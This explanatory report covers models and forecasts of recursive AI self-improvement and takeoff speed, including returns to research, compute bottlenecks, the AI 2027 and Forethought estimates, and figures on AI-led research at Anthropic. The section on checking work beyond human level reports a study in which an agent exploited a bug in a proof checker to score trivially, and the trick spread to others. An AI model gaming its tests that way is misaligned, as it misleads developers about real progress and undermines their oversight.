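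Besides designing a better model, AI can improve its successor by writing proofs, programs and worked solutions for it to train on, as Genewein and colleagues point out. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, without any change to its design. A group of AIs can also divide its work more efficiently and use the computing power it saves to add more members.

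AI could also pass human level by other routes. Developers could keep training larger models on more data with more computing power, which is the only route with a long enough record to support forecasts. They could discover a fundamentally new method, but Genewein and colleagues consider such breakthroughs nearly impossible to predict. Or many human-level agents could form an organization that is superintelligent as a group, either because someone designed it or because the agents began trading services with each other. These routes can all operate at the same time as automated research, which could speed them up, for instance by finding a new method sooner.

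### A model of the loop

To work out whether the loop would accelerate, researchers usually adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

**dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Software efficiency, or how much work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power |
| dA/dt | How fast A is rising |
| L | The amount of research labor |
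| δ | A constant for how productive each researcher is |
| λ | How much extra labor speeds up research |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better |

Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace. If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles.

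Once AI does all the research, the amount of labor depends on the software. If C is the computing power available for running AI researchers, then L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

**Growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)**

If C stays fixed, only the last term changes. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there is more labor, and divides it by 2^β because improvements are harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

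Many papers sum this up in a single number, r, but they define it differently. Chan and colleagues use the ratio λ/β, which they call the "returns to research effort". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses 1 + λ − β, the total exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt once AI supplies the labor. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the first gives 1.5 and the second gives 1.2.

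### How fast growth would accelerate

The speed depends on the difference λ − β, which we can call ε. If A is growing at rate g when AI takes over the research, its growth rate t years later is g ÷ (1 − εgt). The pace is therefore n times as fast after

**t = (1 − 1/n) ÷ (ε × g)**

Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year. This makes g about 1.1, since e^1.1 is about 3.

| ε | What happens to the pace | Gain in A by then |
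|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ten times as fast after 1.6 years | 100-fold |
| 0.2 | Ten times as fast after 4.1 years | 100,000-fold |
| 0 | A keeps tripling every year | – |
| −0.2 | Half as fast after 4.5 years | 32-fold |

The ratio λ/β doesn't determine the speed by itself. It is 1.5 both when λ is 1.5 and β is 1, and when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but ε is 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. With the same "returns", the pace can therefore increase tenfold in 1.6 years or in 4.1.

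The gain in A matters because software can't improve forever. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organization Forethought, assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI automates the research. A 100-fold gain would use up only two of those orders of magnitude, but a 100,000-fold gain would use up five, which is most of the room for improvement if the limit is six.

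Software keeps improving even if ε is negative. If ε is −0.2, software is more than 300 times as efficient after ten years as at the start, and it improves by about 40% in the following year. If its efficiency had kept tripling every year, it would be about 60,000 times as efficient after ten years.

These examples assume that progress starts at today's pace, but it could start faster or slower. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of equally good AI ones might speed it up immediately. Holding hardware fixed might slow it down, because today's progress depends partly on companies adding more chips every year.

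### Estimates of the returns

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated λ/β for three fields of AI. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field, and output by the field's average rate of software progress. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, so doubling the research input more than doubled software efficiency in every field.

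Language models had the highest central estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error) both extended below 1, and the wider one ran from 0.38 to 2.71. The data therefore favor acceleration but don't rule out that the loop slows down.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. For example, many language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision research, but the count of language model papers leaves that research out. The output measure is also weak because it is a single average growth rate, which can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

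Ho and Whitfill therefore describe a second method, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. If software progress is steady, the returns equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They estimate yearly growth rates of 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. They give computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research input, based on OpenAI's research spending. Research input then grew at about 1.15 a year, which puts the returns at about 0.96, just below the threshold. Including academic research would raise this figure, because academic research has probably grown more slowly.

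Chan and colleagues use the estimates from papers. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is faster than tripling every year. On these figures, the pace would be ten times today's after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

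The λ value of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, although Jones put λ into the model to represent duplicated effort. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this is unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than the two numbers in it. But the 17-month figure depends on the difference between those numbers. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, ε would be about 0.28 and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 40% longer.

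Another problem is that the estimates measure the efficiency of training, whereas the equation L = C × A holds exactly if research reduces the computing power needed to run AI. More efficient training gives a company a more capable model for the same computing power, rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues have to assume that a model's value as a researcher rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

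Ord says the usual version of the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill similarly say that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. A human-level AI that became a thousand times cheaper to run would still be at human level, so this version of the model reaches superintelligence only if large numbers of copies are enough. Ord still regards this version as a rough lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

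### The time around the loop

If ε is positive, the model predicts that A will become infinite on a particular date. In the examples above, this happens after 1.8 years if ε is 0.5 and after 4.5 years if it is 0.2. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field takes this literally. People who use the model generally think that growth may follow its curve for a while and then hit some limit.

Ord objects that the curve depends on every improvement feeding back into research instantly, while real loops take time. An AI might improve the software tools around it in seconds, but developing a better training method takes months and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time.

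If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, the loop can run only a finite number of times before any given date. Each run adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite however large the improvements are. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in finite time only if it grows without limit over repeated runs and the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once they run on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. If every doubling took at least a month, only a finite number would fit.

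Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on a fixed date. If A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it will eventually overtake any exponential but always stay finite. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more likely. He suggests that progress might accelerate while AI shortens the loop, settle into a fast exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and then level off as AI approaches some limit.

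Training seems to be the main obstacle to a shorter loop, since Chan and colleagues say that a large training run can take three months or more. In their projection, the ninth doubling of software efficiency would take only about two weeks. To keep that pace while still taking three months per generation, a company would have to fit six doublings into each generation, making each model about 64 times as efficient as the last. This is possible under Ord's mathematics, but it is much harder than making gains of today's size more often.

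Companies may be able to avoid some of the delay by improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also suggests that more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten both training runs and experiments. However, if a method halves the computation needed for training, a company can use it to produce the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but can't get the full benefit of both.

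Ord's argument refutes the prediction of infinite growth but doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff. He points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress. He also warns that measuring the returns over a short period can't show whether an explosion will happen, because that depends on how the returns and the generation time change later.

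### Ideas that get harder to find

Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They also call sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in a finite time, "a strong assumption", citing a 2024 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad.

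They reply that a company could increase its number of AI researchers 18-fold in hours or weeks by moving chips from other work or installing new ones. They expect that in a little over a year, AI will become cheap enough to allow this without extra spending. This is a good reason to expect a burst of progress, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would last. If research goes ten times as fast, the easy discoveries also run out ten times as fast. The model already includes this effect as β, so whether the acceleration lasts still depends on whether λ is larger than β.

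λ would also have to stay larger for a long time. On Chan and colleagues' figures, software has to become about 360 times as efficient before the pace is ten times today's, and they accept that the returns must eventually fall below 1. Economists have mostly tested the model on growth of a few percent a year, so there is little evidence of how it behaves when research labor grows a hundredfold in months or years.

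### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers doesn't supply more of it. How much this matters depends on how well extra research labor can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labor can largely replace experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually caps the pace of research. If it is 0, research needs labor and computing power in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra computing power.

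Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labor and computing power are strong substitutes, so a software-driven explosion is plausible. In the second, they assume that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0, which means that more labor can't make up for limited computing power. They had little data on companies' research computing and wages, so both results are uncertain.

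In the case between these extremes, σ is exactly 1. If computing power then has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, doubling the number of AI researchers increases the research input by only about 26%. This cuts the returns to a third, which lowers the central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. At that level, progress from the loop would slow down over time. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months doesn't include this adjustment, because their calculation leaves out limits on computing power.

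*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as it is today. This ceiling depends heavily on how much experiments matter. It is 2^5, or 32, if labor and computing power have equal weight, but (3/2)^5, or about 8, if computing power has two-thirds of the weight. Even an eightfold speed-up would be dramatic, but once extra labor stopped helping, progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

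The dispute is largely about how big experiments have to be. If small experiments are informative, better software lets a company run more of them on the same chips. If experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs, better software doesn't help much, because companies will use the same gains to make those runs more ambitious. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI may learn to do this better.

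Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle this. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although few organizations could afford the largest tests.

### Tasks that AI can't do

If AI automates most research tasks but not all, the tasks left to people will limit how fast research can go. By Amdahl's law, research can't go more than 100 times as fast if people still have to do 1% of the work. Research can therefore keep accelerating only if the share left to people keeps shrinking.

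*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating more efficient AI from AI that can do more kinds of task. Each 1% advance in technology increases the research that AI can do per unit of computing power by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. For example, if μ is 0.5 and people start with 10% of the tasks, doubling the level of technology leaves them with about 7%. If that share doesn't fall, efficiency gains help less and less, because extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether research would also overcome limits on that computing power.

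*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that extra computing power for running AI becomes less valuable if human labor doesn't grow with it. A 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues is more optimistic. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that an explosion could in principle happen despite tasks that are hard to automate, if AI automates both software and hardware research fast enough. This doesn't quite answer the objection to a software-driven explosion, since it relies on hardware improving too.

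Nobody has good data on which tasks AI will automate last. GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. The next model may solve them, or this kind of work may remain difficult for AI for years.

### What AI can learn

AI systems that do AI research would also need data to train their successors. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may struggle to write useful training examples for a system that is more capable than they are.

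Simply training models on their own output can make them stagnate or get worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a more promising method, in which a model uses a lot of computation to search for better answers and the developer trains the next model to produce those answers directly. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding. A lot of AI research is also easy to check, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Answers in biology are harder to check because doing so often requires slow and expensive experiments.

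AI that does AI research could widen the gap much more in some fields than in others. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed in every field, even with unlimited effective compute, because some fields have no clear way to score an answer. An AI might become far better than people at AI research and mathematics but remain ordinary at diplomacy.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human ideas can't form fundamentally new ones. They think a current model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity if its training text were as large as today's but contained only the science known before Newton, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If new concepts have to come from slow contact with the physical world, faster AI research won't produce them much sooner. But nobody has shown that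 the barrier exists, and Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AIs might go far beyond human level even if the barrier limits each member.

### Checking work beyond human level

A research loop can improve AI only if there is a way to tell whether the new model is better. This gets harder above human level, because people can no longer supply the right answers or judge the work quickly enough. Developers can have AI write new tests or use goals with no maximum score, such as scientific discovery. But discoveries are rare, so a loop that relied on them would be slow.

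AI agents under pressure to get high scores may also exploit mistakes in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it make a hard problem trivial, and the trick spread quickly. Some other agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the study think the agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human.

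Genewein and colleagues expect bad tests to make self-improvement stall or go wrong. Going wrong is worse for the developer, because the scores would keep rising. The developer could build several generations of models before discovering that they had mostly become better at passing its tests.

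## How long the step to superintelligence might take

Forecasts of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence range from a few months to many decades. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI can improve, and partly because they use different starting and end points.

### Four ways to time a takeoff

In his 2014 book, Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He measures from when a machine reaches roughly the ability of an ordinary person with books and tools to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Most recent forecasts are moderate on this scale, including those usually called fast.

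In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging the speed of AI takeoff by world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore bring far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. He expected a slow takeoff because AI somewhat below human level would already be extremely useful.

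In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) measures the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily do 100%. A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, defines AGI as AI that can readily do all of these tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's period ends about where Bostrom's begins, so his main figure doesn't cover the step to superintelligence.

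The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as follows:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher's judgement and automate all AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
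| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first milestone, an automated coder, needs only one skill, so it could arrive before human-level AI. The last milestone compares AI with individuals, so it is easier to reach than Genewein and colleagues' standard, which requires outperforming large organizations. Two forecasters could therefore hold compatible views even if one expects two years from automated coder to the easier kind of superintelligence and the other expects ten years to the harder kind.

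Christiano's test measures AI's impact, and the other three measure its capability. Sarma and colleagues likewise treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. A superintelligence might run in a data center for months before hospitals or factories changed much. Rapid economic growth could also come before superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo about the scenario, describe AI progress pausing at the level of top experts in the mid-2030s while countries cap economic growth at one doubling a year. The economy would then be growing at the rate in Christiano's test for a fast takeoff, years before superintelligence.

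A takeoff is discontinuous if one system is so far ahead of the last that it skips levels of ability. A fast takeoff doesn't have to be discontinuous. If some ability doubled every week, it would grow about 8,000-fold in three months and still pass through every level in between. A fast takeoff gives people less time to study each generation of AI. A discontinuous one is worse in one respect, because the intermediate systems they could have learned from never exist.

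### The estimates

Surveys of experts give the longest estimates. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers and others how soon superintelligence would follow machines that could do most human jobs. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. These answers are old, and experts' views can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median predicted date for high-level machine intelligence itself moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

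Davidson guessed that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. In his simulations, the median time for this was three years. At the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would take four years. Davidson's model is faster because in it investment rises and AI takes over part of the research. He thought the next step, from AGI to superintelligence, would probably take less than a year.

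*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give a median estimate of about a year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder.

In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated how much progress would fit into a year once AI did all the AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Whether that is enough to reach superintelligence depends on how capable the AI is at the start.

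*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy. In its model, discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Ord's objection to infinite growth applies here too, so the result is better read as extremely rapid growth within six years.

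Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures model, gave his own estimate in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His median time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a 20% chance that it would take more than about ten.

| Estimate | Date | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom survey | 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 | – |
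| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | AI vastly better at all professions | 60% within 30 years | – |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% | Median 3 years | Investment keeps rising |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year | – |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year; 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years | No increase in training compute |
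| Forethought | 2025 | AI does all AI research | None | 60% chance of 3+ years of progress in under 1 year | No increase in computing power |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Computing power keeps growing |
| AXRP (Lifland) | 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years | – |
| Davidson and colleagues | 2026 | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Infinite growth | Within 6 years | Simple simulation |

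Subtracting one median forecast date from another can give a badly misleading estimate of the time between two events. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median dates were about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts, but his median time between them was only about 1.25 years. The two figures can differ because both steps have a small chance of taking very long. If two steps each independently take 1, 2 or 10 years with equal odds, each has a median of 2 years, but the median for both together is 11. The median completion dates are therefore nine years apart, even though the second step has a median of only two years.

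The AI Futures Project has since changed its forecasts twice, mostly changing when takeoff starts. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that AI's ability to write software had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also forecast a slightly faster takeoff. A second update, in the summer, forecast a somewhat slower takeoff because it accounted for a company having to train a new model before it benefits from better software. The AI Futures Project also said that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any government slowdown.

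### How the AI Futures model gets its result

For the original *AI 2027* calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long human researchers would need to complete each step without AI's help or more computing power. They also guessed how much AI would speed up the research at the start and end of each step.

| Step | Human researchers alone (median) | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times |
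| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

If the speed-up grows at a constant percentage rate from 25-fold to 250-fold, the 19 years shrink to about 3.6 months. The same method gives just under five months for the first step and two months for the last, bringing the total to about ten months. The published median is a little longer because each step might take much longer than its median.

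The speed-ups start low because research involves more than coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next, so they estimated that research overall would be five times as fast.

The human-only times are little more than guesses. For the last step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. A median of one year fairly summarizes what Kokotajlo and Lifland believed, but the width of that interval shows that they had little evidence.

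The December 2025 model replaces these guesses with a simulation in three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The third begins when AI matches the best human researcher at this skill, after which it does all the research.

By then, better coding hardly helps, because the company has limited computing power for experiments. Research taste matters more, since a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. Progress accelerates from taste alone only if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find.

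The model's outcome is a ratio, b, which is the time AI takes to double the speed of research divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. The median parameters in *AI 2027* give a b of about 0.7. In the new model the median is 1.2, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Six doublings, somewhat less than the increase in *AI 2027* from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, would then take about nine months if b is 0.7 and two and a half years if it is 1.2. The value of b varies widely across the new model's simulations, falling below 1 in 38% of them and below 0.7 in 17%. Takeoff can still finish when b is above 1, because the model also includes growth in computing power.

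Three inputs determine b: how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than the median ones do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The second accounts for most of the difference from *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that it is the most important input for a fast takeoff and that hardly anyone has studied it publicly. He and his colleagues estimated it from how long AI took to move through the human range on other measures. Those times vary enormously, with image recognition taking three years and chess taking 49.

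There is now a little direct evidence about AI research taste. In the summer update, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast it improves by about 10%, based on a forthcoming test from P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo was already using a figure about 30% higher than Lifland's new one. In preliminary results from the same test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks whose answers can be checked. Researchers mostly need taste for questions whose answers nobody can check yet, so the test may overstate the AI's taste.

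In December 2025, the model's estimate was a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years. Lifland raised this to 60% because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy, and that companies will switch to research that needs fewer experiments. These reasons are sensible, but he relied on judgement to decide the size of the increase.

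In the model, takeoff also tends to be faster if it begins sooner. If AI automates coding soon, that suggests progress takes relatively little computing power and research, so the later steps should be quick as well. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below 0.7, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because a later takeoff would start with much more computing power, which might make it extremely fast.

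### Criticisms and the forecasters' replies

The most technical criticism concerns how the forecasters predict when an automated coder will arrive. They originally relied on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In most of their simulations, each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, pointed out that near this amount, the horizon required for an automated coder hardly affects the forecast, because even raising the requirement a thousandfold would add almost no time.

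Lifland replied that this depends on how sharply the curve bends. He thinks it has to bend eventually, because an AI that can beat the best person at tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon. He also thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. These arguments support some acceleration but don't show when it will happen. Lifland calls the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations. In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that assuming a plain exponential would push back his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034.

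Other critics found mistakes in the *AI 2027* timelines model. Lifland credits Peter Johnson with pointing out problems. The AI Futures Project later admitted that the model had not properly accounted for software improvements getting harder to find, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. Correcting how the model handled AI's contribution to research delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about two years, and other changes brought the total delay to about five years. Lifland accepts some of the criticisms of the details but rejects the claim that this kind of modelling has little value.

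The summer update tries to rely less on time horizons. It adds two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

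The answer depends heavily on the present uplift. It would take almost four years if uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, and 13 months if it were 4. A reader of the update questioned whether a large speed-up would let a company dismiss its programmers, since AI could make programmers 20 times as fast while remaining useless without them.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The reason is weak because the same few people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The dates are also for the start of takeoff, so their agreement doesn't make the estimates of its length more reliable.

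Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a broader objection. It expects AI to become central to AI research but friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition. Wang and colleagues' experiments provide some support for this, since one team of 100 agents did worse than a team of 64. The AI Futures Project has partly accepted the point. Besides adding training time to the model, its forecaster Brendan Halstead now gives a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch even the fastest takeoffs to at least six months. Such delays would rule out a takeoff of a few weeks, but progress would still be far from a straight line.

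Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test takeoff models as rigorously as others test climate models. Kokotajlo might not object much, since he trusts the AI Futures model less on takeoff speed than on when AI will automate coding, though he calls it the best available model of an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the acceleration has begun

People who say that AI has started to improve itself may mean different things. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), a note by two of the nine people who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the confusion to conflicting definitions of the term. A company can use AI to build better AI without progress getting any faster. The note still treats it as an open question whether to expect an acceleration.

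Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the share of AI research done by AI. Its index, released in September, rates the company's research and engineering work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

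Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If the company used the same method throughout, though, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the ratings.

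The index measures the share of the work that AI leads, which is a poor guide to the pace of progress. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true figure could be higher, because AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead. It could also be lower, because people still have to supervise the AI, and researchers may not have done many of the tasks without it.

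Estimates of the speed-up itself vary widely:

| Source | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, about Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Coding, median of 30 heavy users | 1.25 times |
| Anthropic staff, about Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Coding, geometric mean | 4 times |
| METR study | Coding | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Kokotajlo | Coding, overall judgement | 2 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | All AI research labor | 1.7 times |

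AI Futures Project collected these figures. The rise from 1.25 to 4 is weak evidence of a trend because Anthropic's staff were judging their employer's product, and the two surveys used different groups and different averages. METR's study was independent, but METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Even if Greenblatt is right, overall progress may not have sped up much. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power has about two-thirds of the weight in AI research. If so, making labor 1.7 times as productive raises the total research input by only about 19%. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of larger budgets and better chips.

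This makes the recent speed-up in AI's abilities difficult to interpret. METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2024, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland put its doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought this probably wasn't the start of an explosion, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including some he wouldn't expect to bend upward, and companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2024. He expected the pace to fall back once they could no longer expand it so quickly. It hadn't fallen back by April, but that doesn't mean AI's own research caused the speed-up.

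The AI Futures Project estimated in the summer that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. AI's effect on the speed of research was much further behind schedule than most of the other measures. The forecasters now think this is partly because they overestimated that effect at the starting point, but they believe AI has begun to speed up progress by more than a negligible amount.

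Sarma and colleagues suggest taking short timelines more seriously once AI "substantially" automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's figures, the company is about halfway to that threshold if only work Claude leads counts, but passed it some time ago if work Claude does under close direction counts too.

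## Who would have access to the most capable systems

Takeoff speed affects who gets to use the most capable AI, as well as when it arrives. A developer that is four months ahead of everyone else has a modest advantage if AI improves slowly, but the same lead could give it an enormous advantage if AI research speeds up.

Access is already unequal. Developers use their models before anyone else can, and give some customers abilities they withhold from others. Customers with more money can pay for a model to work longer on each problem. Countries and companies with plenty of chips and skilled engineers can build or run systems that others can't.

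### Developers and approved customers

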